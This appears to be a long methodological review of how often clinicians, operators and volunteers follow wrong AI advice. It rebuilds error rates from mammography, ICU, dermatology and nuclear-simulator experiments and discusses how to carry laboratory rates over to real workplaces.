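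Physicians given the flawed set put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the group with error-free advice. The 76.1% figure averages three cases with wrong advice and three with right advice, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give a. If these physicians did as well as the other group on the three cases with right advice, they got about 62% right on the cases with wrong advice, and a is about 0.38. The adjusted difference between the groups, 18.3 percentage points, implies an a of about 0.46.

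NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest performed like the comparison group, the physicians who read a wrong recommendation erred roughly 50% to 60% of the time. Analysts should use this higher figure if they model the decision to consult the software as a separate step, and the lower one otherwise. The trial had no unaided group, so some of these errors might have happened anyway. It also had no untrained group, so it shows that trained physicians still follow wrong advice but not whether the course helped.

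A similar trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 AI-trained physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on those. This effect is large, but it may not carry over fully to practice. Other models may detect an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one that a language model made itself, since language models may miss the same errors.

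Some researchers leave the model's own errors in place. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with no advice or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time when GPT-4 gave it as a plain answer, about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 63% to 80% of the time when it came first in a list of five possibilities.

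These adoption rates are lower bounds on a, because a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis can still write down a different wrong one. They also come from very few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong on only 5 of the 20 cases in the plain format, 4 with reasoning and 7 with the list. The formats didn't fail on the same set of cases, so differences between cases could explain some of the gap between 30% and 80%.

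### Reconstructing a from switches

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used the design with a first answer. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw the answer of a language model together with the medical texts it cited, rated whether each text supported the answer, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The errors were again the model's own. Chanda and colleagues report the switches in enough detail to rebuild the whole picture:

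| | Decisions | Wrong before advice | Wrong after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | 92 | 44 | 61 |
| Advice right | 644 | 171 | 67 |
| All | 736 | 215 | 128 |

The value of a is 61/92, or 0.66, and b is 67/644, or 0.10. Without advice, the physicians were wrong on 48% of the cases that the model would get wrong and 27% of the others. Because the cases that were hard for the model were also harder for the physicians, comparing a with their overall unaided error rate of 0.29 would make the wrong advice look about twice as harmful as it was.

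The same data give different "switch rates" depending on the denominator. Physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one 23 times, which is 3% of all decisions and 4% of the right first answers. But they got wrong advice after a right first answer only 48 times, and they gave up the right answer in 17 of those cases, or 35%. The other 6 switches happened when the model agreed with them, so people sometimes abandon a right answer even without wrong advice. Stein puts the rate of such harmful reversals at 6% to 11% across clinical studies. Anyone who uses a figure like that as s should first check whether its denominator includes cases where the advice was right.

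Citations seemed to make a big difference. Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited text supported the wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they thought none did. But the citations were not assigned at random, and the wrong answers with convincing citations may have been the more plausible ones.

Most studies of people working with AI report only average accuracy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. These averages can't show whether the shortfall came from people following bad advice.

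The dermatology experiment fits the same pattern for nearly the opposite reason. The model alone would have made 92 errors, and the physicians with the model made 128. They fixed 31 of the model's errors but made 67 of their own on questions where its answer was right. Without those 67 errors, the total would have been at most 92, even if the physicians had been wrong every time the model was (a = 1.0). The team's average fell below the model's because physicians rejected too much good advice, although a was also high. Because average scores combine both kinds of error, they can't supply a value of a in trials such as *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which compared physicians with and without access to GPT-4 and planted no errors.

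### A simulated ward and a simulated plant

Written cases leave out the patient, the room and the other staff. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each patient, they prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI, and prescribed again. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous. The physicians also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

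Physicians stopped 83% of the 76 dangerous recommendations, so *a* was 0.17. If a request for senior help also counts as catching the error, *a* falls to 0.08. Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. In their abstract, Festor and colleagues compare 92% for unsafe advice with 29% for safe advice, but only the 92% includes requests for help.

This value of a is much lower than in the written cases, probably in good part because the planted errors were so large. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the stopping rate. Eye tracking, which worked for 19 of the physicians, supports this explanation. After an unsafe recommendation, they looked more at the recommendation but no more at the chart or the monitor, so they probably recognized the dose as absurd without checking it against the patient. They might have accepted a dose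 that was only twice as high as it should have been.

Festor and colleagues also measured the AI's influence on the dose, defined as the change in the physician's dose divided by the distance between the first dose and the recommended one. A physician who starts at 0.1, sees a recommendation of 0.5 and settles on 0.2 has an influence score of 0.25. These scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A physician could therefore refuse a dangerous dose but still move their own dose toward it, and the stop question would not detect this shift.

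Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, describe the closest industrial experiment, which took place in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. It had 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in four groups. Two groups used paper procedures, and one of these had alarms sorted by priority. The third group had procedures on a screen, and the fourth had those plus an AI system that suggested what to do. After an hour of training, everyone spent an hour on three equipment faults.

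Amazu and colleagues describe the errors in this follow-up but do not count them. Several people did not immediately notice the AI's suggestion, and others skipped crucial steps while using it. Many preferred the screen procedures, and some stopped using the AI when it seemed to conflict with those procedures. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. A related article, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), compares 47 participants with and without the AI. It reports better performance and lower workload with the AI, and possible over-reliance on it.

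None of the three faults involved wrong advice from the AI, so the experiment is evidence about b, as is the Halden study of automated procedures. The layout would be very well suited to testing a, though. Researchers could have the AI recommend the wrong valve in one scenario and use the group with screen procedures to measure the unaided rate. The test would also show whether people use a correct procedure on the same screen to catch the AI's mistake.

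### Carrying a laboratory rate into the workplace

Four of the clinical experiments give an error rate with wrong advice and an unaided rate to set beside it:

| Experiment | With wrong advice | Unaided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG readings by residents, cited by Stein | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Respiratory cases, Jabbour and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Dermatology questions, Chanda and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
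| Treatment decision on one ECG | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The difference varies less than *a* itself, which depends heavily on how hard the cases are. An analyst who knows the unaided error rate for a task could reasonably add 0.1 to 0.2 to get a first estimate of *a*. But four experiments are not many, and the difference may be larger in imaging. In a mammography experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, radiologists' accuracy was 37 to 60 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones.

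Laboratory conditions also distort the difference. Wrong advice is far more common there than in most workplaces. It made up 3 of 6 recommendations in the trials with AI-trained physicians and 2 of 6 in the simulated ward. Catching one error makes people warier of the next recommendation, so the measured a is too low for software that rarely fails. People who volunteer for a study of AI advice may well guess that some of it is wrong, which would also lower a. Chanda and colleagues didn't mention the errors in their invitations, presumably to avoid this suspicion, but Festor and colleagues told physicians that nobody had yet tested the AI on patients in real time.

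The lack of real stakes biases *a* in the opposite direction, upward. No patient suffers if a participant clicks through a written case, and nobody will ask the participant for an explanation afterward. Stein cites an experiment in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors, so a value of *a* measured without accountability is probably too high for a doctor who signs the prescription. Having a colleague in the room may help less than expected, since teams in other experimental work that Stein cites were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag.

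Short exposure could make the estimate of *a* too low, because participants have no time to grow complacent, or too high, because they have no time to learn where the software tends to fail. Experience may not teach them much, however. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians treated simulated patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as highly sensitive to a drug. Most gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was. If wrong advice shapes the evidence that people collect afterward, *a* may change little over months of use.

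Researchers could reduce the bias from frequent errors without running longer experiments by reporting responses to the first planted error separately. Participants see this error before any other planted errors have made them more suspicious, so it most closely resembles a rare failure at work. Using only first errors makes the sample much smaller. The 22 physicians who received flawed advice in Pakistan saw 66 wrong recommendations in total, but only 22 of those were a physician's first.

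## From students and online volunteers to trained professionals

Professionals are scarce, busy and expensive, so most researchers who study AI advice recruit students or online volunteers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured how well people tell right AI advice from wrong. The participants were novices in 20 of them.

An analyst who wants to use such an experiment for, say, hospital pharmacists has to rely on one of three claims:

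- Same rate: if volunteers go wrong in 60% of cases with wrong advice, pharmacists will too. This holds only if pharmacists find the cases just as hard and respond to the advice in the same way.
- Same ratio: wrong advice multiplies errors by the same factor in both groups. The analyst takes the factor from the volunteers and the unaided error rate, u, from pharmacists. The groups can differ in skill, as long as skill doesn't change how people respond to advice.
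- Same direction: if wrong advice makes volunteers worse, it makes pharmacists worse. This can help in choosing between two screen designs, but it doesn't give a number for a risk model.

### Students and operators on the same simulators

Idaho National Laboratory's Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP) can be used to check these claims directly, though it has no AI adviser. In *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) explain that full-scope simulator studies cost too much to produce large samples. They want cheaper data to complement those studies, not replace them.

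The SHEEP database covers 36 nuclear engineering students at Chosun University in South Korea and 36 licensed operators from Korean plants. They worked alone, with paper procedures, on one of two simplified simulators. The Rancor Microworld runs on a laptop and reduces the plant to three windows, while the Compact Nuclear Simulator (CNS) has more systems and harder procedures. The Rancor counts come from 20 students, who had about three hours of training, and 20 operators, who had about two hours of training and between 3 and 36 years of experience.

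Researchers counted errors by the rules of HuREX, the Korean programme that uses full-scope simulators. These are some of the counts that Park and colleagues give in their 2024 report:

| Task | Simulator | Student errors | Operator errors | Student rate ÷ operator rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying plant status | CNS | 9 in 30 | 0 in 30 | – |
| Dynamic control | CNS | 5 in 118 | 1 in 128 | 5.4 |
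| Moving to another procedure step | CNS | 28 in 2,958 | 6 in 3,038 | 4.8 |
| Checking an indicator | CNS | 22 in 1,754 | 10 in 1,786 | 2.2 |
| Dynamic control | Rancor | 22 in 44 | 15 in 43 | 1.4 |
| Moving to another procedure step | Rancor | 9 in 993 | 15 in 982 | 0.6 |

No single factor converts student error rates to operator error rates across these rows. On plant status, operators made 0 errors in 30, so their true error rate could be as high as about 10%, and the students' 30% would still be three times that. On dynamic control in Rancor, the students' rate was only 1.4 times the operators', a difference that could be due to chance. Operators did worse than students at moving between procedure steps in Rancor. That could also be chance, or perhaps experienced people feel freer to move ahead of the procedure on a toy simulator.

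Error rates depended more on the simulator than on whether participants were students or operators. Operators made errors in 35% of dynamic control tasks in Rancor and under 1% in CNS, both simplified simulators, and in about 5% in the full-scope training sessions. The students' rate in CNS, 4%, was closer to the full-scope figure than the operators' rate in either simplified simulator. That is probably luck, but it shows that recruiting real operators doesn't make up for an unrealistic task.

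As in HuREX, the counts include errors that people later corrected, so they understate the operators' advantage in final outcomes. In Rancor, operators corrected 12 of 52 errors and students 6 of 68. In CNS, operators corrected 3 of 27 and students none of 82.

The long-term plan is to estimate the gap between students and operators and the gap between simulators, and then infer what operators would do in a full-scope control room. Multiplying the two gaps would work only if the student-operator gap were the same on every simulator. For dynamic control, that gap was a factor of 1.4 on one simulator and 5.4 on the other, though the second figure depends on a single operator error.

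### Automation and an ambiguous coefficient

In some Rancor startups, participants raised the reactor's power with automatic rod control, and in others they moved the rods by hand. Students made more errors on the automated tasks, which Park and colleagues report at the 90% confidence level. Many of them let the automation run and stopped watching the core temperature, although the reactor shuts down if it passes 399°C. The effect was not significant among operators, but their estimated effect was in the same direction, so the data don't show that automation affects operators differently.

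The size of the effect is unclear. The report lists "regression coefficients" of 2.651 for everyone, 4.119 for students and 1.683 for operators, and describes the first two as multiples of the human error probability. Coefficients from a logistic regression are normally log-odds. If these are, automation multiplied the odds of an error by about 14 for everyone and about 62 for students. A factor of 62 is hard to reconcile with the correlation between automation and errors among students, which was only 0.094. The published numbers are therefore probably mislabeled odds ratios, but an analyst should confirm this with the laboratory before using either interpretation in a model.

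The programme has since begun collecting data automatically. *Rancor-HUNTER* (Ulrich, Boring and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with on-screen procedures that log each action and calculate error probabilities. Newcomers can produce useful data after 30 minutes of training, and longer training can narrow the gap between them and operators. The on-screen procedures could presumably also display a wrong step, which would make the system a cheap way to measure *a* in students and operators side by side.

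### Experts and non-experts given the same advice

A few experiments have given experts and non-experts the same wrong advice. The largest clinical one, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who read chest X-rays less often. Each person diagnosed eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. The label made no difference to diagnostic accuracy, even though radiologists rated the "AI" advice as worse.

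Among radiologists, 27.5% got both wrong-advice cases wrong and 28.3% resisted the wrong advice both times. The figures for the other physicians were 41.7% and 17.3%. Everyone had exactly two such cases, so the rest must have got one right and one wrong. This gives an a of 0.50 for radiologists (137 errors in 276 decisions) and 0.62 for the other physicians (158 in 254).

Gaube and colleagues also report that accuracy was about 40 points higher with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice for radiologists, and 38 points higher for the other physicians. That puts the right-advice error rate, b, at roughly 0.10 for radiologists and 0.25 for the others. Changing the advice from right to wrong added about the same number of points to both groups' error rates, but it multiplied the radiologists' errors by about five and the other physicians' by two and a half. "Same difference" would therefore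 have worked well here, but "same ratio" fails. The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show whether either pattern holds for wrong advice compared with no advice.

In a forecasting experiment by Logg and colleagues (2019), 70 US national security professionals and 301 online workers made four estimates, saw advice from either an algorithm or other people, and could then revise. Online workers gave more weight to the algorithm than to people. The professionals gave little weight to either, which made them less accurate than the online workers when the advice came from an algorithm. The advice was good on three of the four questions. On the fourth, it gave a 12% chance to an event that then happened, so ignoring it was the better choice. The pooled result therefore mostly reflects the accuracy lost by rejecting good advice.

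*AI Knows Best?* comes closest to what an analyst needs, because it measures unaided errors on the same kinds of cases. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online volunteers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. In each set of 20 items, GPT-4's label was wrong on four. The researchers made sure the first five labels were right so that nobody lost confidence early. These are the error rates with no label and with a label but no explanation:

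| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Volunteers, no AI | Volunteers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items the AI got wrong | 0.516 | 0.660 | 0.536 | 0.755 |
| Items the AI got right | 0.251 | 0.206 | 0.223 | 0.134 |

The tutors shifted their answers less toward the AI's, whether it was right or wrong. Since the AI was right 80% of the time, the volunteers did better overall. Without AI, the tutors were no better than the volunteers, and their average age was 22, so the result may apply more to people who think of themselves as experts than to people with greater skill.

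*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found a more favorable pattern when it compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation, and then confirmed or changed their answer. When an AI was wrong on the easier images, the predicted chance of switching to its answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. Cadets were no more likely to reject correct advice. They seem to have been more selective, unlike the tutors and the security professionals, who were more stubborn.

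These percentages count only people who gave up a right answer, so they are closer to the switch rate s than to a. The public survey took place in 2022 and the cadet survey in 2025. In practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. Many people in the public sample may never have learned the task. Practice scores didn't predict who followed wrong advice, but the gap still makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to military training. Cadets are also students. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

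The literature review in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) says that experts generally tend to rely on AI too little and novices too much. This may be partly because the two groups work with the advice differently. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while doing a data analysis with an AI agent. The experts broke up the agent's plans and questioned its output, while the novices pasted and accepted it. All 20 had professional jobs, so an analyst can't reliably tell from job title alone which group they are modeling.

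### Carrying an odds ratio across

Multiplying professionals' unaided error rate by a ratio measured in volunteers can give impossible results. If wrong advice triples the error rate among volunteers and professionals err 40% of the time unaided, the estimate for professionals is 120%. Using odds avoids this problem because the odds of an error, p / (1 − p) where p is its probability, can grow without limit while p stays below 1.

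Chen and colleagues' data show how the calculation works, and the tutors' actual result provides a check:

1. On items the AI got wrong, volunteers' error rate was 0.536 without the AI and 0.755 with it. The odds are 1.16 and 3.08, so the odds ratio is 2.67.
2. Tutors' unaided error rate on such items was 0.516, which gives odds of 1.07.
3. Multiplying 1.07 by 2.67 gives 2.84.
4. Converting back, 2.84 / 3.84 gives a predicted a of 0.74.

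The tutors' actual rate was 0.66. The method assumes that wrong advice multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor in both groups, but for tutors the factor was only 1.8. Because the two groups were equally good unaided, using the odds ratio was hardly better than copying the volunteers' raw rate, which would have given 0.755.

The choice of measure matters much more when professionals are more skilled. If they err on 10% of such cases without advice, the volunteers' odds ratio gives an a of 0.23, the tutors' factor gives 0.17, and the volunteers' raw rate still gives 0.755. The two lower figures are far more believable, and 0.23 also falls within the range of 0.2 to 0.3 that an analyst would get by adding 0.1 to 0.2 to the unaided rate, as the clinical experiments suggest.

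The factor may not stay constant across such a large gap in skill. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice multiplied the odds of an error, relative to right advice, by about nine for radiologists and about five for the less specialized physicians. If unaided comparisons behave the same way, an odds ratio from lay people would be too low for experts. The tutors' results suggest it would be too high. An analyst should use a range wide enough for both possibilities, and can give lay data less weight when combining them with data from professionals.

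### Skill, accountability, incentives and habit

The difference in unaided skill is the easiest to correct for. A hospital can have its own pharmacists work through test cases without any AI, including cases the software is known to get wrong, and use their error rate as u instead of one measured on volunteers.

Accountability is harder to correct for, because it doesn't always reduce errors. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that some people decide worse because they anticipate what a third party wants. Unlike an online volunteer, a pharmacist who has to justify every departure from the software, but never agreement with it, has a reason to agree.

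Researchers often pay volunteers for accuracy so that they take the task seriously, but payment doesn't remove the influence of advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned money. Professionals can often ask a colleague or order another test, so an experiment that forces everyone to answer may record an error where a professional would have deferred. Rewards can also differ between groups in a single study. Logg and colleagues entered online workers in a raffle for $10 and the security professionals in one for an iPad.

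Training and familiarity with the tool are difficult to separate. The cadets had taken part in a curriculum that includes AI and scored higher than the public on AI knowledge and experience. They switched about twice as often when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when told testing was still under way, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. Professionals who know a tool's test record might therefore follow it more selectively than volunteers who are new to it. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) warns that online workers are used to technology and may rely on AI more than most people do.

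### Online participants who click through or ask a chatbot

The same paper warns that online workers may use outside chatbots to complete a study even though the recruitment platform forbids it. If people in the no-advice group do this, u is no longer an unaided rate. In the group with planted wrong advice, the chatbot will often contradict the error, so a comes out too low. Suppose that participants who don't use a chatbot err on 60% of the wrong-advice cases, but a fifth of participants use one and err on only 5%. The measured a is then 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49 rather than 0.60.

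Careless participants distort the result in a different way. On a question with two options, someone who clicks at random is wrong half the time, with or without advice. If the true values are u = 0.10 and a = 0.40, the odds ratio is 6.0. If one participant in five clicks at random, the measured values become 0.18 and 0.42, and the odds ratio falls to 3.3. An odds ratio can adjust for a difference in skill but not for random answers, which here would make wrong advice look much less harmful than it is.

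Researchers can partly address repeat participation and undisclosed outside help. Logg and colleagues planned to exclude responses from repeated IP addresses, which catches some people who take part twice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) includes an exit questionnaire about whether participants consulted a web search, notes or other people, and promises full credit whatever they answer. Some will still deny using outside help, so the share who admit it is a minimum.

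Response times can help identify people who aren't reading, and can also reveal a problem with the task itself. In Chen and colleagues' study, tutors and volunteers both averaged only six or seven seconds per item when the AI gave a label without an explanation. An error rate measured at that pace may suit someone clearing a long queue of alerts, but it is a poor basis for estimating what a pharmacist does after opening the patient's chart.

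## Reader studies in medical imaging

In reader studies, clinicians interpret images from past patients with and without an aid. Researchers use biopsies, follow-up or an expert panel to establish which of the patients had the disease. Reading old scans at a workstation is close to a radiologist's real job, so these studies avoid much of the guesswork in applying results from volunteers to clinicians.

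### Reading every case twice

In the standard design, called "multi-reader multi-case", every reader interprets every case once with the AI and once without. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans. In the first session, each radiologist read one set of scans with AI and the other set without. After a washout period of at least four weeks, they read both sets again with the conditions swapped.

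Comparing readings of the same scan with and without AI controls for differences in difficulty between scans. A washout period between the two readings gives readers time to forget what they saw. Some readers start with AI and others without it, so that practice or boredom affects both conditions equally.

Some researchers have every reader work with and without AI in the same order. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme interpret 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 with AI six weeks later. The measured effect of the AI therefore includes the effect of anything else that changed between the two rounds.

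### Headline measures that hide a

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that the reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it that the reader calls negative. A reader who calls more scans positive gains sensitivity and loses specificity. Researchers therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

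*ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a typical result in which readers' sensitivity rose by three points to 86% with AI, their specificity rose by two points to 79%, and the AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89. Readers with AI therefore missed 14% of cancers. If the software failed to mark 10% of the cancers, then 0.10·a + 0.90·b = 0.14, where a is the readers' miss rate for unmarked cancers and b is their miss rate for marked ones. An a of 0.20 with a b of 0.13 fits this result as well as an a of 0.90 with a b of 0.06.

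The AUC is an even less direct measure of error rates, because it can improve without any change in decisions. In *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025), 12 radiologists had a 4% higher AUC on 150 mammograms with AI, but their sensitivity and specificity did not differ.

### Splitting the cases by whether the AI was right

To recover *a*, an analyst has to sort the cases into four groups: cancers the AI marked, cancers it missed, healthy patients it flagged and healthy patients it passed. For omission errors, *a* is the rate at which readers also miss the cancers the AI missed. For commission errors, it is the rate at which they also flag the healthy patients the AI flagged. The unaided readings of the same cases give *u*.

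Taib and colleagues report results this way, and had picked cases to make it possible. Their 60 mammograms included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy women whom it flagged. Kim and colleagues give enough detail to do the same for false alarms, if recommending a follow-up scan for a harmless vessel counts as an error:

| Wrong advice | Readers | Unaided error rate (u) | Error rate with wrong advice (a) |
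|---|---|---|---|
| Missed breast cancer | 10 screening readers | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| False alarm on a mammogram | The same 10 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| False aneurysm | 3 residents | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| False aneurysm | 3 board-certified radiologists | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| False aneurysm | 3 board-certified neuroradiologists | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The breast screening readers had the same value of a for both kinds of wrong advice, but the AI's misses doubled their errors, while its false alarms reduced them. If the two kinds were averaged, wrong advice would appear to add only about 0.07 to the error rate. The clinical experiments suggested adding 0.1 to 0.2 to u as a first guess, which would have been too low for the misses and in the wrong direction for the false alarms.

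AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which false prompts seem to have helped readers. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did with the AI. The software showed a prompt for any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, and the prompts on this mammogram scored 35, 35 and 10. The readers may well have taken a score of 35 as reassurance. In another study with the same company's software, researchers set the threshold for a positive reading at 40, and by that rule the AI was right about this woman. The values of a and q depend on this threshold.

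The study did not cross over the reading order, so both changes could also have occurred because readers recalled fewer women in the second round for reasons unrelated to the AI. The eye-tracking data offer some support for an effect of the AI, since readers looked at fewer points per second on the cancers it had missed (0.44 against 0.47), but that difference is small.

In the aneurysm study, the false alarms led residents to recommend follow-up more than twice as often. This effect does not appear in the overall specificity, which was 0.79 with and without AI.

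### Why 140 readings are not 140 observations

Ten readers and 14 missed cancers give 140 readings, and it is tempting to compute a confidence interval as if these were 140 coin tosses. But one subtle cancer can fool all ten readers, and one careless reader can miss cancers all day. An analyst wants a rate that applies to the next radiologist and the next patient, so both the readers and the cases have to count as random samples from larger populations. Roughly, with R readers and C cases,

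variance of the estimate = (reader variance)/R + (case variance)/C + (leftover variance)/(R·C)

Suppose that a averages 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between readers and 0.25 between cases (both standard deviations are invented). The coin-toss calculation gives a margin of about ±0.08, while the formula gives ±0.16. Recruiting 100 readers instead of 10 would reduce the formula's margin only to ±0.13, because there would still be 14 cancers, but it would reduce the coin-toss margin to a misleading ±0.03.

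Kim and colleagues defined their sample size as the number of readings, 360, which exceeded their calculated minimum of 208. But the experiment had only nine readers and ten scans with false alarms, so its p-values are probably too low. The rates in the table for groups of three readers are very weak evidence about other readers.

### Planted errors in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment behind the drops of 37 to 60 points mentioned earlier. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps determine the next step in care. They saw suggestions from a sham AI, which were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

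| Experience | Error rate with right suggestion (b) | Error rate with wrong suggestion (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Moderately experienced | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Very experienced | 0.18 | 0.55 |

The three experience groups performed almost identically when the AI's suggestion was correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would miss the differences between them. The groups differed when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that this group had more than 15 years of experience on average.

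These are the most alarming figures in the imaging literature, but they call for caution because Dratsch and colleagues report no unaided readings, so u is missing. Even when the AI suggested the right category, readers chose another one about a fifth of the time, which suggests that neighbouring categories are hard to tell apart and that u would be substantial too. A wrong category also need not lead to a wrong action. Conversely, in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents who had picked the right category still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate 19.4% of the time.

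A newer experiment includes unaided readings and less obvious errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI plus heatmaps of the image regions that influenced its output. The team shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the readers. Readers followed 65 of 180 wrong recommendations (36%) when the advice came before their own decision, and 61 of 180 (34%) when it came after a first read. Giving a first answer made almost no difference here, although in principle it should protect people.

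With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 18% and 17%. Familiarity may explain part of the drop, because the heatmaps came in the last phase, when readers were seeing the same mammograms for the third time. The reported odds ratio for the AI-first cases is 0.56 after adjustment, a much weaker effect than the 0.38 from the raw counts. Applying 0.56 to the original 36% gives a rate of 24% with heatmaps, not 18%.

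The Milan team say their results show the direction of the effect and how far design can change it, but not how often it happens in screening. That seems right, because the study had two readers at each experience level and used an AI that was wrong far more often than any hospital would tolerate.

### The AI's own errors, and 140 radiologists

In the largest experiment in this area, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) gave radiologists chest X-rays with or without AI predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. They did not alter the AI's mistakes. They concluded that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own reading, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came from the same image. Underweighting should lower a and raise b, much as in the dermatology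 experiment, where physicians rejected a lot of good advice.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used the same experiment to study which radiologists benefit from AI assistance. It covered 140 radiologists, 324 patients and 15 possible findings. 107 of the radiologists read 60 patients each, half with AI and half without. The other 33 read 60 patients under all four combinations of with or without AI and with or without patient history. The radiologists gave each finding a probability from 0 to 100, and Yu and colleagues measured error as the absolute difference from a reference probability.

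When the AI was within 20 points of the reference, it improved the radiologists' answers by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, it made them worse by 16.8 points (95% interval 9.4 to 24.3). Only 371 assessments involved errors that large, compared with 176,130 in which the AI was within 20 points. Large AI errors occur naturally so rarely that even a study with 140 radiologists includes few of them, which is the main argument for planting some deliberately.

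Calculating a requires the individual readings, because an average shift of 17 points doesn't show how many decisions became wrong. If a reader acts on anything above 50, a shift of that size turns a 40 into a wrong decision but leaves a 10 below the threshold. The individual readings are public in the Collab-CXR dataset, which *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) cites, so an analyst could choose a threshold and calculate a without recruiting anyone.

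The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Predictions that were 20 to 60 points too low improved the radiologists' answers by 2 or 3 points, while predictions that were too high by the same amount worsened them by 3 to 5. In Taib and colleagues' mammograms, the harm came when the AI flagged nothing. The two results may not conflict. Yu and colleagues' reference is itself a probability, often in the middle of the range, so a low prediction can bring a radiologist who is too sure of a disease closer to it. When a biopsy has proven cancer, lowering the estimate only makes it less accurate. Yu and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from these patterns about how radiologists use the predictions.

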